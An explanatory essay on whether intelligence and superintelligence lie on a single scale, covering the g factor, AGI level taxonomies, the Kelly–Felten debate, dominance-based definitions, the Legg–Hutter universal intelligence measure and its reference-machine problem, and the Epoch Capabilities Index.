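# Is superintelligence one dimension or many, and which dimensions are neglected?

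## What does it mean to say that intelligence has one dimension or many?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Much of the writing about it, from the 1960s on, treats intelligence as a single quantity, so that one mind can have more of it than another and a machine can pass the human level. Other authors hold that a mind has many abilities, and that a system may be far better than people at some and far worse at others. On this view, a claim that one mind is more intelligent than another is incomplete unless it specifies which abilities are being compared.

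### The line from mouse to machine

In everyday speech, we often rank animals, people and machines on a single line, with a chimpanzee above a mouse, a professor above a dunce, and this year's chatbot above last year's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, draws such a line in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. He puts a mouse, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end, and extends the line far to the right. The two humans are close together because he thinks their brains differ only by small adjustments to one design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. In Yudkowsky's account, they disagreed about the spacing, but neither objected to using a single line.

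In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this picture the linear model and trace it through the literature on superintelligence. They start with Alan Turing's colleague I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. But Good also compared people and machines one ability at a time, giving machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination (quoted in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, organism.earth).

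The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its present vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest", which, taken literally, requires many abilities at once. But when he describes how a machine might get there, he uses a single scale. The system starts below the human baseline, reaches rough parity with it, then matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and finally goes far beyond that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a forecaster can't plot intelligence growing exponentially over time without some linear ordering of minds to put on the vertical axis.

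### Profiles, dominance and weights

A scalar view of intelligence ranks every mind by a single number, or scalar. The alternative is a capability profile, which lists a system's levels on several separate abilities. For example, three invented systems could be scored from 0 to 10 on three abilities, with a typical adult scoring 5 on each.

| | Mathematical proof | Long-term planning | Reading other people |
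|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| System B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| System C | 4 | 3 | 5 |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, so C ranks below both under any weighting that gives every ability a positive weight. B also dominates the typical adult, but by far too small a margin for anyone to call it superintelligent.

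A scores higher than B on proof but lower on planning, so their ranking depends on how much each ability counts. With equal weights, both total 18. If proof counts double, A leads 27 to 23; if planning counts double, B leads 25 to 21. In general, A ranks higher exactly when proof has more weight than planning, and the scores don't determine which weights to use. A also has a jagged profile, meaning that it is far above the human level on some abilities and below it on others.

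Judging that A dominates C requires only the order of the scores within each column. Adding up a row requires the much stronger assumption that a point of proof and a point of planning are worth comparable amounts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine doing this for the whole of cognition by dividing it into types of task, weighting the types, scoring a system on each, and combining the scores by some formula, perhaps one that penalizes gross incompetence at anything important. The system might score 3.56 on Model X, but they argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and yields a very different figure. This is a good objection to ranking A against B, but it doesn't apply to the judgement that A dominates C.

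### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that intelligence is one thing may mean that a single capacity or process produces intelligent behaviour, that scores on different tests are positively correlated, or that one number describes a mind well enough for some purpose. People often mistakenly treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes the dispute over the claim about the mind. In the paper's terms, realists believe that one universal computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that systems can be meaningfully ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all of this. A pluralist might cite the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the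 distance and direction it has travelled. This method suits open desert but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better, so there seems to be no best navigator in general. A realist answers that ants and people both approximately solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. The pluralist replies that this single problem exists only in the analyst's description.

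If any strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species qualifies, and Oldenburg and colleagues accept that the word then no longer distinguishes anything. They also note that realism, the belief that there is an optimal way of solving problems, does not require a strict ranking of all systems, since different systems may be optimal under different limits on resources.

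The statistical claim has its classic evidence in human testing. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different tests correlate: people who do well on one tend to do better than average on the others. He proposed that every test draws on a general factor, *g*, together with something specific to that test. In the simplest version of the model, a person's score on test *i* is

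score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × *g* + *eᵢ*

where λ*ᵢ*, the loading, measures how strongly the test depends on *g*, and *eᵢ* is the part peculiar to the test. If the scores and *g* are on a standard scale and the peculiar parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, for instance, correlate at 0.56. A general factor in this sense is one statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores on many tests.

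A general factor such as *g* can fit people's test scores even if no single mental ability underlies them all. Suppose that memory, vocabulary and spatial sense vary among people independently and equally widely. One test draws equally on memory and vocabulary, another on vocabulary and spatial sense, and a third on spatial sense and memory. Every pair of tests then correlates at 0.5. A single general factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each test reproduces those correlations exactly and accounts for half the variation in the scores, even though no skill contributes to all three tests.

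Human brains may or may not work like that toy case, but it shows how psychologists can agree on the correlations and still disagree about what they mean. Oldenburg and colleagues describe a dispute between realists, who think *g* reflects a unified cognitive capacity, and pluralists, who think it is a useful construct that may not correspond to any natural kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel lean toward pluralism and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argues that evolution and the nervous system prepare people for a number of more specific intellectual operations. They ask what solving verbal puzzles has in common with human vision, which picks out shapes and positions in a cluttered room and has proved hard to replicate in computers. Excluding vision from general intelligence would exclude a large part of human cognition.

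*g* is also limited because it is a pattern in the differences between people. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would contribute nothing to it, however much intelligence that ability required. The data also come only from humans. Language models, the systems behind current chatbots, can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence, because a correlation between solving puzzles and wider competence in humans need not carry over to a machine. Whether AI models differ from one another along a common dimension is a separate question, and answering it requires data on models.

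The practical claim can be true even if the other two are false. A consumer price index combines rents, bread prices and train fares, which often change at different rates, using weights that statisticians choose for a particular purpose. People find the index useful for setting pensions, though not for deciding whether to buy bread, and nobody supposes that it measures one underlying price. A single score for intelligence could similarly be useful for some decisions and not others, without measuring one underlying ability.

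### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a system about as able as a person at most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ widely in what they require. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, reviews nine of them. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must be highly autonomous and better than people at most of the work that has economic value. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan defines it as a system that can *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that generality is what counts, so the leading language models of 2023 already qualified. Morris and colleagues reply that a system also has to perform well enough, and that being willing to attempt any task is not sufficient if its results are not reliably correct.

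The bar for superintelligence also varies. In *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) well above any individual. As a rough illustration, they require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to need perhaps a tenth of the time. They treat AGI and ASI as regions on a continuum, based on a theoretical measure of average performance over all computable tasks that gives more weight to simpler ones. They add that actual systems may well have jagged profiles relative to people on actual tasks, so their account includes both a continuum and a profile.

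Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and the word also refers to the speed of that transition. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI, as in Good's argument. Bostrom suggested in an earlier essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), that a takeoff might have such large effects because human brain power is arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. If so, machines that supplied whatever brain power consists of would speed up nearly everything.

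### Different ways of being more than human

Even Bostrom, whose account uses a single scale of intelligence, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which are described in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves as it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, adds that this last form must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

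These forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. Collective intelligence helps when a task splits into parts that can be done in parallel, though some of the gain is lost to communication. It is not obvious what it would mean to multiply quality by ten.

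Bostrom calls the tasks that a form of superintelligence handles well at the outset its direct reach, and the three forms differ in this. He thinks their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could eventually build the others. This lets him admit several dimensions and still speak of superintelligence in general. But the argument concerns where systems end up if they have the time and ability to build the other forms. Two systems with the same indirect reach may be good at quite different things in the years before that.

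### Performance, generality and autonomy

Morris and colleagues place AI systems on a grid instead of a line, with performance and generality as its two axes. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The shortened version below leaves out a bottom level for things that are not AI, such as calculators. Morris and colleagues made the placements in September 2023 and call them approximate.

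| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (first called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
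| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this cell is ASI |

AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish are thus superhuman without being anywhere near superintelligent.

A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, though it may do far better on some. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore Emerging overall. Reducing a profile to one number this way requires deciding what counts as "most", just as weighting requires choosing weights. In the invented example, systems A and B tie at 6 if "most" means two abilities out of three, but B leads by 5 to 3 if it means all of them. Morris and colleagues don't set a percentage, though they expect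 it to be very high and probably below 100. They also want developers to publish the mixture of levels behind the rating. They observe that the order in which abilities arrive can matter for safety, and that strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous.

The breadth axis is cruder than the depth axis, with only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make this complaint in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks. They propose five degrees of generality, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. Google DeepMind has since moved closer to a full profile. Its *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities on which an AGI should match people because, it argues, existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust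 human comparisons.

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale with six levels: no AI, AI as a tool, as a consultant, as a collaborator, as an expert, and as a fully autonomous agent. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, but Morris and colleagues leave it out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival definitions of AGI against a list of criteria, rates them highly for being explicit about this. They say greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people choose, so a company could build an AGI and use it only as a tool.

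## Does the lack of a single scale make "smarter than humans" meaningless?

### Kelly's argument and Felten's reply

In his 2017 essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against the idea that AI will soon surpass people and take over. The first of his five "heresies" is that intelligence is not a single dimension, which in his view makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He says people usually picture intelligence as a scale like loudness, rising from small animals to geniuses, and he thinks this repeats the old mistake of ranking species on a ladder with humans at the top. He prefers a chart by David Hillis of the University of Texas, in which lineages branch outward from the centre of a disk and all living species, including bacteria, cockroaches and humans, sit on the rim.

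Kelly argues that if minds fell on a single scale, we could rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas in the right order, and no known measurement does that. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which is far beyond a person's ability, though its other abilities are weak by comparison. He expects AI to produce many more such mixes of strong and weak abilities, including kinds of thinking that no animal has, and predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

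The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and is therefore far better at the position, however the skills are weighted. A machine could be more intelligent than a person in the same way.

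I think Felten's example refutes Kelly's first heresy as he words it, but it doesn't affect another argument in his essay. Kelly says engineers can't optimize every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each thing. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class outdo the human body at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. On this argument, "better than us at everything" is meaningful but won't happen.

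That is a prediction about engineering, and it has two problems. First, the trade-off only constrains systems with the same total resources. If every system had 18 points to distribute among three abilities, none could beat another at all three, since a gain in one ability would require a loss in another. But a system with 30 points could beat an 18-point system at all three, and the owner of a data centre can buy more computing power, whereas nobody can buy a bigger brain. Second, one system can contain many specialists. If it correctly passes each task to the component that does it best, it is as good at each task as its best component for that task. Genewein and colleagues allow a single artificial superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. If such collections count as one system, Kelly's concession that machines as a class already outdo our bodies weakens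 his argument.

### No privileged list of goals

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a better argument than Kelly's. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. No finite being succeeds everywhere. Nearly all human plans fail immediately in the deep sea, in the Earth's crust or in interstellar space, and people can't sense electric fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in place. We would do badly on a test of a dolphin's daily problems. Yet we tend to test other minds on the small set of tasks that matter to humans, and they ask why apes, who presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, shouldn't be the standard instead.

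Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that listing all possible goals and environments and weighting each one would not remove the bias, because nothing determines how finely to divide the list or how much each item should count. They give the example of crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is flexible problem-solving. An old doctor may have more of the first and a bright student more of the second, and nothing determines how much of one equals a given amount of the other.

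This argument convinces me that no single number is the right measure of intelligence. But it proves less than Kelly wanted, because some comparisons give the same result under every sensible weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They are right to compare whole minds this way, without a single scale.

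They also predict what advanced AI will look like, drawing on the philosopher Susan Schneider's forthcoming paper "The Global Brain Argument", which they quote at length. Schneider describes "savant systems", which are superhuman at some things and far below ordinary adults at others. She puts chatbots in this class. Their skills are broader than those of chess or Go programs, and they already surpass people in several ways, but they fail at things that most adults find basic. To exactly match a normal human on ordinary tasks, a chatbot would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects and improved in others. Schneider warns that anyone who waits for a humanlike AI as the sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard, because superintelligence could arrive without that stage.

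This warning applies even to people who believe in a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a hiker must pass the three-quarter mark on the way to a summit but needn't take the same path as other hikers. Similarly, a system and a person could have the same total but quite different profiles.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and conclude that Schneider's "hyperintelligence" is much likelier than a general superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually all intellectual tasks. Taken literally, this is close to trivial, since Schneider's hyperintelligence includes superintelligence as well as savant systems. They presumably mean that savants are the likelier outcome. They argue that people will probably keep some areas of strength because AI has a different architecture from ours. But a different architecture is only a reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven, and even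 very uneven abilities can all be above the human level. If AI systems keep improving at everything, however unevenly, the remaining human strengths could disappear one after another.

### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a spoof dated 1 April, claims to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning. It could mean matching the average person's height, weight or volume, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. The paper argues that infinitely many such measures exist, that people who predict large machines never say which one they mean, and that any future machine will surely be larger than us on some measures and smaller on others. It adds in a footnote that lamp posts already appear to exceed human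 size "in narrow dimensions".

The joke works because its premises are more or less true and its conclusion is absurd. Size has many measures, and a bus is larger than a person on all the ones anybody uses. So having many measures doesn't imply that "larger than a person" means nothing, and the same inference is just as invalid for intelligence.

The spoof doesn't show that a superhuman AI is coming, though. Height, width and weight usually rise together, so many things, such as buses, are bigger than people in all three. If cognitive abilities don't rise together, AI systems may stay better than humans at some things and worse at others, much as a lamp post is taller than a person but narrower. We can't tell from the analogy with size which to expect.

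In *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* (2025), a post in his newsletter AGI Friday, Daniel Reeves accepts that current AI is drastically superhuman at chess and drastically subhuman at being a useful employee. He defines AGI as the point when we can no longer identify any way in which AI is less capable than people. He argues that there will be a day when this has happened, even if it is as hard to identify as the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimp.

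Then he notices that his own example has a problem, because adult humans aren't smarter than chimps in every way. He answers that this stopped mattering, since people irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive cars on the Moon, and chimps survive because people let them. This is a different criterion from the one he started with. He now counts only the abilities that let a species or a machine reshape the world, which means he is weighting abilities for a purpose. I think that is legitimate, since a person worried about extinction has a good reason to care more about engineering than about remembering where acorns are buried. But the definition that requires AI to have no remaining deficiencies is then too strict for his purpose, because an AI could become dangerous long before meeting it.

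Reeves developed the post while arguing with the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who evidently wrote the comment beneath it explaining where they still disagree. He predicts that however skilled AI systems become, they will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to us and really are bad for them. A system may learn to work around its weaknesses, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but if it attempts something very big, it will run into some tasks it does badly. Easwaran still sees a danger to humanity, but he expects it to look weirder than the usual story, in which an AI smoothly solves every problem in its way.

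Image recognition already provides a good example of such failures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that normally labels pictures well will mislabel it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues which found that these programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Optical illusions fool humans, but we don't conclude from them that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, if a system mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, we can infer little from that mistake alone about its other abilities. Such failures are consistent with both of the views that Oldenburg and colleagues describe. Realists about intelligence tend to attribute them to engineering problems that more data or larger models will fix, while pluralists attribute them to a fundamental mismatch between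 kinds of mind.

How much odd failures matter also depends on how finely we divide the tasks. Suppose a system answers 990 of 1,000 medical questions correctly and a doctor answers 900, including 5 of the 10 that the system missed. The system is better at medical questions overall but worse on those five. If every question counted as a separate ability that the system had to match, we could hardly ever say that one mind was better than another at a whole subject like medicine.

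### Superintelligence without a scale

Felten's example can be turned into a definition. Choose a list of *n* abilities. For each ability *i*, let *hᵢ* be the human level, *sᵢ* the system's level, and *mᵢ* the margin that we would call "greatly exceeding" people at that ability. The system is superintelligent if

*sᵢ* ≥ *hᵢ* + *mᵢ* for every *i* from 1 to *n*.

This is dominance with a margin, and like plain dominance it needs no weights. Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" comes very close to it, but "virtually" allows a few exceptions. So his definition doesn't need the single scale he often uses.

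Defining "smarter than humans" by dominance still requires us to choose the list of abilities, the margins, the permitted exceptions and whose performance counts as the human level. These choices are somewhat arbitrary too. But a system far above the human level on every plausible list would satisfy the definition whichever list we chose, whereas the ranking of two uneven systems may change with the weights. Dominance can therefore identify extreme cases but can't rank most others.

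The definition also makes the arrival of superintelligence depend on the last ability to reach the required level. If a system's descendants pass that level on ability *i* at time *tᵢ* and don't fall back, they become superintelligent at the latest of the times *t₁*, …, *tₙ*. By then, machines would already be far ahead of us at many things. Felten similarly says that machines would surpass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, with no single moment of overtaking.

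A strict pluralist would object even to comparisons within one ability, such as comparing how an ant and a person find their way home. That objection may be right about ants, but it is weaker for the tasks relevant to superintelligence, because people set those tasks and decide what counts as success. A proof, for example, is valid or invalid whatever kind of mind produced it. Oldenburg and colleagues report that realists regard superintelligence as the main risk from AI, while pluralists worry about separate threats in separate domains. If superintelligence can be defined by dominance, a pluralist who accepts task-by-task comparisons has no reason to rule out the realists' worry.

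### How often one profile dominates another

The definition would be of little use if dominance almost never happened, and it almost never would if scores on many abilities were independent. Suppose that two systems, A and B, have scores on *n* abilities, all drawn independently, with both systems' scores on each ability coming from the same distribution and no ties. A beats B on any one ability with probability 1/2, so it beats B on all of them with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is one in eight for three abilities and less than one in a million for twenty.

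Now suppose that each score is the sum of a general part, which is the same for all of a system's abilities, and a special part, which differs for each ability, with all these parts drawn independently from the same bell curve. Any two abilities then correlate at 0.5. A beats B on a given ability if A's lead on the special part is greater than B's lead on the general part (either lead may be negative). So A dominates exactly when B's general lead is smaller than all *n* of A's special leads. These *n* + 1 leads are independent draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and A dominates with probability 1/(*n* + 1).

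| Number of abilities | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2 |

With twenty abilities, a moderate correlation makes dominance about fifty thousand times as likely as it would be if the abilities were uncorrelated. So counting the dimensions of intelligence can't settle the dispute. Splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and so on lengthens the list, but it barely changes the chance of dominance if the new items rise and fall together. We need to know how strongly abilities are correlated among AI systems, and we can only learn that by measuring those systems.

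The calculation compares two systems drawn from the same population, whereas a forecast about superintelligence compares future AI with people, whose abilities stay roughly the same. Suppose that some future system has a 95 per cent chance of beating people at each of 100 abilities, independently. It would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of beating them at all 100, but about a 99 per cent chance of beating them at 90 or more. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel could be right that humans will keep some strengths, even if a system that meets Bostrom's definition arrives. Most of the disagreement may be about how many exceptions "virtually all" permits, and which ones, since exceptions in running a company or a laboratory would matter much more than exceptions in origami or wine tasting.

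### Legg and Hutter's universal scale

Some theorists still try to measure intelligence with a single number. In the main attempt, *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

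In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. One of their examples is a game in which two coins land and the player earns a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess one. Almost any puzzle, game or job fits this form, and the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter restrict the total reward in any environment to at most 1, and include every environment that a computer program can simulate. An agent *π* then has the score

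Υ(*π*) = the sum, over every computable environment *μ*, of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every additional bit halves an environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns should score well on average.

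Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one that takes 2 bits to describe and a complicated one that takes 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32.

| | Reward in simple environment | Reward in complicated environment | Score | Score if the two lengths are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.106 | 0.063 |
| Specialist | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

The generalist scores nearly twice as high as the specialist, even though the specialist is perfect in the complicated environment. Legg and Hutter draw the same conclusion about real machines. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, ranks below a crude program that records which actions earned rewards and usually repeats the best one, because Deep Blue can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe. At the top of the scale is AIXI, an idealized agent that considers and plans for every computable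 environment it might be in. Legg and Hutter don't know where people rank. Human brains are specialized for human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not score much lower than people.

No one can compute the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it a theoretical definition that isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) also criticizes the score for giving the simplest problems very high weight. A task that takes a thousand bits to describe has a weight of 1 divided by 2 to the power 1,000, so being able to do it adds practically nothing to the total. The same is true of most abilities that people have in mind when they talk about superintelligence. An agent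 that could cure diseases would probably do well in simple environments too, and so score highly, but the cures themselves would add almost nothing to its score.

Oldenburg and colleagues see the formula as a clear expression of realism, because adding up rewards from different environments presupposes that those rewards can be measured on a common scale. Legg and Hutter would answer that their weights come from the theory of computation and so avoid the cultural bias of ordinary intelligence tests. If they were right, this would meet Chilson and Schwitzgebel's challenge to find a non-arbitrary weighting, but one arbitrary choice remains.

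### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, a universal computer that can simulate any other. They argue that the choice of machine makes little difference, because a program for one machine will run on another if a fixed translator is added. If the translator is 100 bits long, no complexity rises by more than 100 bits, which is negligible for a string that needs a million. But the formula puts complexity in the exponent, so 10 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. The last column of the table uses a different reference machine, on which the complicated environment takes 2 bits to describe and the simple one takes 5. The specialist now scores four times as much as the generalist.

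Marcus Hutter later helped to show how bad the problem is. For any version of AIXI, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. The supposedly most intelligent agent now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

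Such machines look rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should consider them unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller to derive one mathematically, which failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. It also may not exclude much bias, because a machine that weights one rigged environment a thousand times as heavily as all the ordinary ones together needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to pick the universal machine with the fewest internal states. That would settle the choice by convention, which is roughly what Chilson and Schwitzgebel say any such scale must do.

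Comparing agents by dominance needs no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, meaning that it does at least as well in every one and better in at least one. If two agents differ in the rewards they can earn somewhere, then at some point they act differently after the same history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as the supposedly weaker one does and nothing to an agent that acts otherwise. The supposedly weaker agent does better there, so it isn't dominated. This is true even of an agent that acts at random. A definition of superintelligence by dominance therefore has to leave out most environments, so Bostrom's definition needs the words "of interest".

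*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, makes the same restriction. It uses the Legg–Hutter score as the theoretical measure behind its continuum of intelligence, which has AIXI at its far end, but says that this use "is not literal". It allows that the tasks could be limited to those of current and future human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI. It also acknowledges that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. Its working definition of artificial superintelligence requires superhuman abilities "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". This is dominance with exceptions, so the definition would still be usable if the Legg–Hutter score turned out to be worthless.

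They limit the human experts in their comparison to the technology of 2010 because human abilities grow with technology. Without the limit, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Garfinkel and colleagues make a similar argument in their spoof, where humans can reach any size by standing on chairs or on one another. They also claim to prove that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together. Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative definition that also addresses this problem, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set it aside partly because it may be much harder to meet, since people could keep amplifying their own abilities with AI.

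### Learning efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that adding up performance measures the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalize. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training. Leike and Hutter give the example of a program that does nearly as well as AIXI on the Legg–Hutter score by looking up AIXI's first moves in a sufficiently long memorized table. The program would learn nothing, so its score on Chollet's definition should be very low.

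Chollet's measure is still relative to a scope of tasks. He chooses a human scope and argues that tests of general AI should assume knowledge similar to what people start with, so he accepts the dependence on human interests that Legg and Hutter tried to escape. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. A system trained on a million lifetimes of text could outperform people at every task on a list but learn more slowly than a child. It would be superintelligent if judged by its skill at those tasks, but less intelligent than the child on Chollet's measure.

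## Do AI models differ from one another along one dimension?

The more closely AI models' abilities rise and fall together, the more likely it is that one model can beat another at everything. A model that does well on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) usually does well on others, much as Spearman found with people and mental tests. Researchers disagree about how much of this pattern comes from the models themselves and how much from the choice of models and tests.

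### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, ranks models on a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which was designed to compare models over many years. No single benchmark allows this, because early models fail almost everything on a hard benchmark and later models pass almost everything on an easy one. Many pairs of models have also never been tested on the same benchmark.

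The method gives each model *m* one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark *b* gets two numbers, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, a much weaker model close to 0, and a much stronger one close to 100. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models have been tested on benchmarks from both models' sets.

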